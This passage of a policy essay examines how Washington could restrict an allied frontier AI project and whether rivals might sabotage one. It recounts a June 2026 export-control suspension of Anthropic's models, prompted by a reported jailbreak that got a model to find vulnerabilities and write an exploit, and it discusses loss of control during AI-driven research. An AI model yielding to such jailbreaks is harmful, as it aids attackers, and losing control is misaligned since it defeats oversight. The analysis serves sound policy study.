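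Nuclear programmes leave better records than most ventures because they need buildings and imports, but they are still hard to count. Gerzhoy finds that twelve of twenty-seven American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The other fifteen may have trusted the United States, feared its reaction, or never wanted a bomb. A 2007 Carnegie Endowment essay describes the campaign against Taiwan's programme as "successful" and "mostly secret", but adds that even the approaches to Chiang met with "incomplete success". American pressure had begun in the late 1960s, according to the National Security Archive, but outsiders would have known little about it without the declassified papers and a Washington Post story in August 1976.

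This secrecy matters because Miller and Lanoszka disagree about whether allies learned from how the United States treated others. Miller thinks the United States had no credible reputation for stopping its allies' nuclear programmes until the 1970s, which would help explain why West Germany did not expect such harsh treatment. In his view, other allies had more reason to be careful after it acted against South Korea and Taiwan. Lanoszka doubts that they learned much, because the United States acted quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. Suez was a much clearer warning to other allies than this private coercion, which would do little to discourage them if Lanoszka is right.

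Patrons have also quietly tolerated allies acting alone. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. In the meantime, it built up a large civilian nuclear industry, and its officials secretly studied whether to acquire a bomb. The United States could have applied pressure because it supplied about 90 per cent of Japan's imported uranium and enrichment services, but Nixon and Kissinger applied little. The two economies were so closely connected that sanctions would have hurt both, and Washington also feared a backlash in Japan. Lanoszka concludes that Japan ratified the treaty for domestic political reasons.

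### Two kinds of "Suez moment"

Writers now use "Suez moment" to mean either that a patron stops an ally from acting, as the United States stopped Britain, or that an event exposes a great power's weakness. Both happened to Britain at once in 1956, which is why people confuse the two meanings. Engelsberg Ideas, for instance, describes Suez as the moment when British statesmen realised they could no longer rely on the American alliance "to simulate being a great power".

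In *How a US "Suez Moment" Could Hollow the US Alliance System*, Nemeth uses the phrase in the second sense, with the United States in Britain's place. He asks what would happen to American alliances after a visible military setback against China, such as a failed defence of Taiwan. In his theory, lasting defence cooperation depends on a shared sense of community, a history of working together, and gaps in each country's forces that its partners can fill. After a defeat, allies would doubt that the United States could fill their gaps. If they still felt part of one community, the alliances would shrink and adapt, much as Britain kept useful military ties after it lost its empire. Otherwise, the treaties would survive mainly on paper. Nemeth thinks the first outcome is arguably more likely.

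He accepts that the comparison has limits, since the United States has the world's largest economy and Britain in 1956 had a middling one. He considers the parallel mainly psychological. He also notes that Britain gave way to financial and diplomatic pressure rather than military defeat, but does not list this among the differences. It seems an important one, because Britain's shortage of dollars and American support is a poor guide to how allies would react to a defeat at sea.

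The two meanings also conflict, because a patron can veto an ally's plans only while the ally needs something from it. After the kind of defeat Nemeth describes, allies would expect less from American protection and would have less to lose by ignoring Washington. He expects some dissatisfied allies to try to become self-reliant, in extreme cases with nuclear weapons. To restrain them, the United States would then have to rely more on money and technology, which worked best on Britain and South Korea.

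## What could a patron withhold from an ally's frontier AI project?

In 1956 Britain could invade Egypt with its own ships and aircraft, and needed American help mainly to deal with the consequences. An ally's AI project would need American products before it could start, especially advanced chips and access to the best existing models, and Washington could withhold both. It could also restrict cloud computing, make it harder to hire American-trained staff, or put pressure on the ally's trade and defence.

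### What a project would need

Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that a serious frontier AI project by *middle powers*, meaning rich countries other than the United States and China, would cost about $500 billion over four years. He warns that he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

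| Item | Leicht's guess | Where American consent matters |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion | The chips |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters on side | $80 billion | Nowhere |
| Staff | $65 billion | Hiring from American labs |
| Rented and requisitioned computers for the first months | $25 billion | Any capacity that American firms own |
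| Buying up existing AI companies | $25 billion | Mostly nowhere |
| Electricity and the grid | $13 billion | Nowhere |
| Renting foreign AI agents | $3 billion | All of it, if the agents are American |

These items add up to $486–511 billion, and chips and data centres make up nearly three-fifths of it. Some of the smaller guesses are inconsistent. For example, he allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years, though the error hardly affects the total.

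The estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many chips the project would need. Leicht assumes it would need as much computing power as one big American lab already plans to build, because it would have fewer customers to serve but perhaps more research to do. He estimates about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts and costing roughly $92,000 to $100,000 each, including the buildings. He rejects the much lower figures quoted for Chinese models because they cover only a final training run, not the experiments before it.

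He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if all went well. He doesn't expect anyone to try, because governments would have to risk their finances on what they still consider a speculative bet. He invites sceptical readers to treat the plan as proof that it could never work.

### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips, and the US government can ban their export. Leicht thinks this would be very easy, since the legal powers exist and American buyers would take the chips the ally could not buy. He also doubts that a government willing to restrict exports of AI models would let a foreign project buy millions of chips to build its own.

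According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, the United States relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China in 2025 because it feared that the Chinese firm Huawei would otherwise take the market. An ally without a comparable chipmaker lacks that leverage, so the United States might refuse it chips even while selling them to its main rival. The ally's best hope is probably Nvidia, which wants as many customers as possible and has more influence with the current administration than most AI companies do.

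A ban on chip exports would work slowly, because it would stop only later deliveries and chips already in a data centre would keep running. A ban imposed in the project's first year would probably end it, but by the fourth year the project would have most of its computers and might continue with difficulty. Washington may therefore have to decide whether to impose a ban before it knows whether the project is worth stopping. Leicht expects many Americans to dismiss the idea at first, and the intelligence agencies to start worrying once the project shows signs of success.

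An ally has no good substitute for American chips. Huawei makes chips, but an ally that bought them in large numbers would look to Washington as if it were changing sides.

The rules also change so often that an ally would find it hard to plan around them, since a four-year project could easily outlast several licensing systems. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* recounts that the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI computing power in January 2025, with three tiers of countries, and that the second Trump administration later withdrew from it.

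### Eighteen days without Fable

Washington can cut off access to models much faster than it can cut off the supply of chips. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who used it to defend computer systems through a programme called Project Glasswing.

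On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

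The Commerce Department issued the directive under its power over exports. Letting a foreigner inside the United States use controlled technology can count as a "deemed export", so the directive could apply even within Anthropic's own offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

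The government's stated concern was national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics, but it understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could also write the exploit. The company had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the order did little to keep those abilities from foreigners.

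Some observers suspected another motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Neither explanation involves anything allied governments did.

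Those governments were still alarmed. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed to rely less on others (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Semafor reported that European leaders were united in calling for frontier models of their own.

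European researchers were much less united. According to The Decoder, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, because American ones could disappear at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable, and preferred contracts for access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Mistral, the best-known European developer, had "fallen far behind", and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity.

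The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on the 30th, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company had agreed to do:

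- look for security risks and deal with them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He also wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

All these conditions applied to Anthropic. Washington asked nothing of London, Paris or Tokyo, and no ally could have ended the order by changing its policy. Humphrey, by contrast, had offered Britain dollars in exchange for withdrawal. Leicht describes the allies as "mere collateral damage" of American domestic policy, and Reiners calls the order a knee-jerk response with the only tool available.

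The episode does show that the US government can remove a leading model from the whole world within hours. But the removal also cut off many Americans from Fable, which Anthropic described as a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users. An order against one country would cut off fewer people unnecessarily, and would probably be easier to carry out than one that depends on each user's nationality.

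### What losing the models would do to a project

An allied project would need existing models mainly to help build its own. Leicht writes that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, already write and run much of the code at the leading labs. Without foreign agents, the project's staff would work far more slowly than their American competitors, so the $3 billion for these agents may be one of the most important items on his list, though it is the smallest.

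The US government might not have to act, because Anthropic, according to Leicht, already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models. He hopes that a competitor such as OpenAI would sell to the project instead, or that the project could offer to run American agents on its own chips.

The project could also use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can switch off a copy already on the ally's own computers. Reiners considers the leading Chinese open models comparable to American models and much cheaper, while Leicht, in another essay, says open models are usually a generation behind. Even if Leicht is right, a model one generation behind can still write a lot of code. The project should depend less on outside models once it has agents of its own, so losing access would hurt most in the first year or two.

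### Cloud capacity and staff

Until its own data centres were ready, the project would have to rent computers, and American companies run the biggest clouds. They could suspend an account as quickly as Anthropic suspended Fable. Leicht would instead have the project take over government supercomputers from the scientists who use them and rent whatever else it can find. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for xAI's Colossus cluster, his entire $25 billion would rent something similar for only twenty months.

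A patron could harm an ally's project without cutting off supplies completely. In his essay on importing AI, Leicht distinguishes between a supplier that raises its prices, one that limits deliveries, and one that stops them. Limiting deliveries suits a patron that wants to avoid a public quarrel. Computing power is scarce, so a cloud company can always say it needs the capacity for its own training runs, and the ally would struggle to prove that the decision was political.

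European governments know about this weakness but have responded cautiously. In 2026 the EU proposed a package of laws on technological sovereignty that would steer some public contracts away from the large American cloud companies. It left out an explicit "Buy European" rule to avoid American retaliation, according to the Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). France wanted a European preference, while Germany favored a more open approach. In September France and the Netherlands asked for better protection of European data from foreign laws and for more European action on frontier models (Government of the Netherlands, *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue*, 2026).

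Staff are harder for Washington to control. Leicht wants most of the project's engineers to come from the leading labs, because they would bring the labs' methods with them. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". The labs can respond by raising pay and letting fewer employees see each technique, and he thinks this will gradually stop the project from getting their methods through hiring.

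The US government could try to stop people from leaving, but many of those the project would want are citizens of the countries recruiting them. Heavy-handed restrictions might even help the recruiters. In June the government barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models, and the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that such treatment would send many Chinese-born researchers home. Canadian and German researchers might go home for the same reason.

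### Trade and military protection

Leicht expects Washington to threaten the participants' trade and security if it wants to stop the project. The president could announce a tariff in a day, though it might take months to do serious damage. The ally could look for other markets or retaliate. Tariffs would also raise prices for American importers, so a trade threat is less targeted than refusing a chip order. But the missing "Buy European" rule suggests that even the fear of a trade threat can change a law.

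Military protection is the hardest form of support to replace, because an ally would need years to find substitutes for American troops, intelligence and nuclear weapons. Washington may not even have to threaten to withdraw it. Leicht thinks Japan, South Korea and Britain are unlikely to be reliable members of the coalition, partly because they need American security guarantees. If so, their need for protection would keep three of the most useful participants out of the project from the start.

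Access to models is also becoming part of defence. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported in July that American agencies were testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. Only a few allies, including Britain, could run evaluations at first. An ally will badly want that access if its enemies can find flaws in its networks faster than it can. Washington could therefore slightly weaken an ally's defence by withholding access, without moving troops or questioning a treaty.

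### What the allies could withhold in return

Britain had little that the United States urgently needed in November 1956. Today's allies are better placed because no country controls every part of the AI hardware supply chain, as Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* points out. The Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the only tools that can print the smallest circuit patterns on a chip. The Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make about half of the world's silicon wafers, the discs on which factories build chips, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. South Korea is a leading producer of memory chips.

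Leicht would use this position as a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped the project from buying chips, the coalition would restrict the machines and materials that the American industry needs. The coalition would aim the threat at Nvidia as much as at the White House, hoping that Nvidia would lobby to keep the sales going. He thinks the threat might work because the coalition would be asking for so little. Americans who expected to win the race anyway might rather tolerate a European project they didn't take seriously than have their own supplies disrupted.

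I find the shield less convincing than the rest of Leicht's plan. The memory chips and wafers come from South Korea and Japan, which he doesn't expect to join. Without them, the coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia would have ASML and some raw materials. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the project, which needs the chips that factories make with ASML's machines. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which would suffer from a dispute it had no part in.

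An embargo on new machines would also act slowly, because factories could keep using the ones they already have. It would mainly limit future expansion, and meanwhile the project would still be waiting for its first chips.

The United States also has some power over ASML. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that US rules can apply to chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington could use these rules to hurt ASML if it refused to supply an American customer, though it couldn't use them to force a sale. The Match Act, which Congress is considering, would go further by letting the US government restrict what ASML sells and services in China, and in June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby against it (IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026)).

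Washington would probably do best to negotiate with the coalition's members one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether Britain could refuse. Each government that accepted would weaken the coalition's protection and raise the remaining members' share of the cost, giving the next one more reason to leave. A coalition that relied on computers in Canada or chipmaking machines from the Netherlands would be as vulnerable to one government's change of mind as France was when Eden halted the Suez operation.

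Leicht's remedy is to make members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no right to take them back. This might hold a reluctant government in the project for a while. But it would make governments much more hesitant to sign, and a country under pressure over its defence might still write off the money and leave.

### Pax Silica

Most of the possible members have already joined an American-led arrangement for the same supply chain. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips and other supplies AI needs and to compete with China. By late June 2026 it had about two dozen members. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands among them. Taiwan had not signed, although the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls it perhaps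 the most indispensable American partner in AI and chips.

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while foreigners were still locked out of Fable. The lockout lasted almost another week. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* describes an awkward clash with a sovereignty agenda that Brussels had unveiled only two weeks earlier.

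France, the most prominent critic inside the EU, described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The Commission confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's machines. If those assurances hold, Europe has kept the leverage that matters most to Leicht's plan.

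The EU got much less on access. Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior official for digital policy, went to Washington to sign and mainly asked for guarantees of future access to American chips and models. Reiners writes that Viola "returned to Brussels empty-handed".

Other critics think this imbalance is the purpose of Pax Silica. An essay published by the Washington International Trade Association (WITA) describes Pax Silica as an attempt to reorganize the world's technology around chokepoints that America controls. In *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), Ding Chun of Fudan University in Shanghai warned that Europe could end up having to buy more American products. The Chinese state owns Tao's newspaper, the *Global Times*, and would like Europe to stay out, but the warning is somewhat credible because Viola failed to get any guarantees.

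Leicht is more hopeful. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he imagines an alliance in which each side supplies something the other needs, though he admits that it would be more open to renegotiation than one based on shared values. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the Pax Silica initiative, leaves less room for an independent project. According to consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, he called digital sovereignty a trap on 23 June and predicted that countries that insisted on owning their models would build small copies of last year's breakthroughs. His argument was less persuasive because another department had cut off the alternative to owning models eleven days earlier.

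### Which lever works by declining to help?

Nothing a patron could withhold from an ally's AI project works quite like the American refusal to lend to Britain in 1956, so what follows is an inference from the sources, and none of them states it.

The closest match to the dollars Washington withheld from Britain in 1956 is access to the next model. Washington took Fable away from people who were already using it, which caused an outcry and hurt an American company. Never giving foreigners the model would have caused much less trouble. On 30 June, with Fable about to return, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when more of its foreign partners could use Mythos 5. An ally waiting for access keeps what it already has, just as Britain kept its remaining dollars, but what it has is worth less each month as American labs move on to better models.

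How a patron could withhold chips depends on the export rules in force. If a sale needs a licence, officials can leave the application unanswered. Otherwise they have to write a new restriction, which Nvidia will fight. The patron could also delay the ally's orders less visibly, because the newest chips are scarce and some buyers always have to wait. Cloud companies can likewise put a customer at the back of the queue.

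To use the other forms of pressure, Washington would have to act openly, by imposing a tariff, withdrawing troops or stopping people from changing jobs. Each action would give someone in the United States a reason to object, as Congress objected to sanctions on Israel in 1957.

Declining to help would also take longer to work than it did in 1956. Macmillan had to announce the reserves every month, but a project without chips would have no similar deadline. Its governments could keep paying the staff and hope for a better American president. They would lose time, though, and that may be enough to defeat the project's purpose. Leicht thinks a project that stays behind the frontier isn't worth having as an answer to American control. A patron that released the chips after a year could not make up the lost time, whereas Humphrey could undo most of the harm to the pound in one meeting.

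## Would an ally's frontier AI project provoke a rival?

At the end of 2026, no American ally was close enough to the frontier for China or Russia to fear its AI project. That could change if governments funded something like Leicht's $500 billion plan, and a rival might then try to sabotage the project. The best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects is about superpowers, so applying it to an ally takes some inference.

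### What the allies have

France's Mistral was already far behind the leaders in June. Canada has Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, and Japan has several smaller developers. South Korea has one of the more organised national efforts. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build home-grown models that reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, so a team that only just met the target would still be behind the leaders.

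Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, one of the world's strongest AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. A rival might likewise suspect that Washington was behind an independent European project.

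Chip counts give a steadier comparison than test scores, which go out of date within months. The plans allies announced in 2025 fell far short of the 3 million chips in Leicht's estimate, though some may have grown since.

| Plan | Chips | Share of Leicht's 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's first large data centre | 18,000 | 0.6% |
| Nvidia's supply to South Korea's government and companies | 260,000 | 9% |
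| Five EU "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | 500,000 | 17% |

Even these shares overstate how many chips a single model would get, because South Korea and the EU meant to divide their chips among many companies and researchers, and nobody planned to use half a million of them for one model.

President Trump sees the race similarly, although he also likes to boast about it. In November he ranked the United States first and China second, and suggested that no other country was close, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

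A rival could still worry about where a project was heading. Even on Leicht's optimistic two-year schedule, the rival would have time to watch the project and decide how to respond before the coalition had anything dangerous.

### Why states might sabotage an AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

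The argument starts from *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone possessed it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might learn to locate its enemies' nuclear submarines and missile launchers. If the state lost control of the AI instead, every country would be in danger. Either outcome would put a rival's survival at risk, so the rival has a strong reason to stop the project early.

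They expect states to escalate in steps:

- Spies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
- Insiders and hackers secretly damage the model, its training data or the factories that make its chips.
- Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
- Armed forces strike the data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary.
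- The conflict widens to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Secret sabotage is attractive because training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so the victim might blame a disappointing model on its own engineers. A rival could also attack openly, since nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

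Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are recommending attacks. They think rivals already have the motive and the means for sabotage, and they want governments to make the standoff safer. Their suggestions include agreeing on what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections.

### Does the argument apply to allies?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the states that bid for AI dominance are superpowers. The paper's main example is an American project in the desert that China would not "sit idle" and watch. It mentions allies only in passing, for instance as countries that should warn each other about suspicious chip shipments.

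The paper's closest equivalent to Leicht's coalition is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which many countries would develop advanced AI together. The paper treats this as a variant of a bid for monopoly and says that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project. It does not consider whether China would react differently to a consortium of France, Canada and Australia.

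Still, the reasoning depends little on the size of the state building the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "any" rival finds its project unacceptably risky. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, applies the logic to any pair of rivals. He adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. Russia is also the nearer enemy for a European project.

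Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If China did that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of them hold.

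For an ally's project, the first of these claims is probably less likely to be true and the other two more likely. China has less reason to expect that Canada or France would dominate it, especially while American laboratories remain ahead. But if China did become that frightened, it might worry less about retaliation from a middle power than from the United States, and the middle power would be more likely to give in. If the three probabilities were 20, 70 and 80 per cent, which are invented figures, multiplying them would give about 11 per cent.

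The invented figures don't account for the patron. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, and note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did. Iran had no nuclear weapons and no superpower bound by treaty to defend it. A NATO member has such a protector, and the treaty would cover a missile strike on a German data centre. This gives a rival a strong reason to limit itself to espionage and sabotage it can deny.

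A rival that wanted to prove it was serious about stopping superintelligence might also damage an allied project as a warning to Washington, because the stakes would be lower. None of these authors discusses that possibility, but it follows from their idea that small attacks can show what a state will not tolerate before it needs to launch large ones.

The patron might also be alarmed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned if a state attempted an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their successors. Their reason is that allies too would suffer if the state lost control of the recursion. On that view, a French attempt could alarm Washington and Beijing for the same reason.

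### How the objections change for a smaller state

Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's work to respond sensibly. Jason Ross Arnold warns that hidden progress or a sudden jump in ability could catch a state off guard, and Iskander Rehman and colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and they think MAIM would reduce the dangers because the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections.

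A coalition of democracies could not keep a project the size of Leicht's secret, because parliaments would have to vote for the money and the data centres would be too big to hide. But a rival that knew where the computers were would still not know how good the model was. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states cannot easily count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its abilities are often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead.

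The politics of the project could make this worse, because governments that ask voters for $500 billion will promise them something impressive, and a foreign intelligence service may take those promises seriously. Patell and Guest argue that the perception of a severe threat may be enough to raise the risk of preventive action, even if the technology could never deliver the feared advantage. They write about the United States, but an ally's speeches might also frighten a rival years before the ally had a competitive model.

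Red lines are another weak point, because AI research becomes automated gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. A state could also increase its computing power so steadily that no single step looked like a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the line. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it lasting months to years, and that a line can deter without being exact. They point out that no one has taken down the US power grid, even though the United States has never specified which cyberattack on it would bring a nuclear response.

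A smaller state has less opportunity to learn where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on continuing talks between rivals to clarify it, and in 2026 the talks on AI incidents were between the United States and China. An ally would have to rely on what the United States told it or open its own talks with China. It might also reach the line while its project was still behind in quality, because Leicht's plan relies so heavily on AI agents that the project could be quite advanced in automating its research. China would have to decide whether that automation was more threatening than the same practice in better American laboratories.

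Some critics think sabotage would achieve too little even if it worked. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or is attacked, so it may as well try to build it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. Repeated interference would slow the project and force its developers to spend money on protection. It would also show how far the rival was prepared to go, and might push the developers towards less dangerous methods.

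Delay is much more damaging to a project that starts behind. Spent evenly, Leicht's budget comes to a little over $10 billion a month. If secret sabotage delayed the project by six months and spending continued at that rate, the governments would have spent about $62 billion for no progress. Meanwhile, their chips would have aged and American models would have improved. A superpower might absorb such a delay, but a coalition whose members already had doubts could break up. Burying the data centres to protect them could cost as much as Leicht's whole budget.

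Rehman's point about incentives may still hold for the ally. An ally that believed American dominance threatened its independence might accept a high risk of losing its programme, because it would be dependent without one anyway.

Sabotage isn't a rival's only choice either. Delaney notes that China may expect to copy American advances or steal the models. If an ally's security were weaker than that of the American laboratories, its project would be worth more to China intact, because China could let the coalition pay for the work and then take the results. The project would then alarm Washington more than Beijing.

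### When a project would cut across American strategy

Theft from an ally could spread a capability that the United States was trying to contain. The ally could also spread it on purpose by releasing open-weight models, as Mistral often has. Hendrycks and colleagues consider public release potentially far worse than theft by another superpower, because nobody can recall a published model, and terrorists could use it to help make biological weapons. They want an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. An allied project that kept to such a ban would trouble Washington much less than one that treated open publication as part of its independence.

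The project would also compete with American laboratories for chips and researchers. Few people know how to train the best models, and an allied coalition would recruit from the same foreign AI scientists whom Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to attract. They cite a survey in which 60 per cent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties.

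Washington might also want to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive war by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. For example, it could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its models follow. They admit that such promises are hard to believe, because a country's intentions may change once it has overwhelming power. An independent ally would make this harder, since an American president cannot make promises about a model that France controls. If Beijing thought the project was secretly American, it might suspect the United States of using the ally to get around its promises.

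### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI risks before the end of Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to Washington (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Another exchange was due by November. The Chinese government confirmed both the dialogue and the channel the next day, but called the talks an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

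On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange promised for that month.

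The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI and not to let AI act alone in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks. Neither government explained which operations counted as major or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

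Nothing the United States and China had announced by late November limited how powerful an AI system either could build, so an ally could have started a frontier project without breaking an American promise to China. Trump told reporters that he and Xi wanted moderate safety regulations, but he also opposed any "globalist" control of the technology. Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade was likely to take up much of their time.

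An ally's project would matter more if the talks produced limits on development. Delaney considers an agreement between the United States and China to slow down together one way a standoff could end. Under such an agreement, each would want proof that the other was not cheating, and China would ask about laboratories in allied countries that used American chips and American-trained staff. The United States would have to bring the ally into the agreement or persuade China that the ally was outside American control, which would be difficult if the United States had approved the chip sales.

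American policy towards China already affects other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies without an American headquarters now needed licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule was aimed at Chinese customers, and Beijing objected to it strongly, but a Thai company trying to build its own data centre would also need permission, even though Thailand is an American treaty ally.

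So far, competition with China has obstructed allied computing more than any bargain with China has. The dispute over chips remained unresolved in Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Washington might restrict an ally's access to chips to keep them from China or, later, to preserve an agreement with China.

### Why Washington might welcome an ally's project

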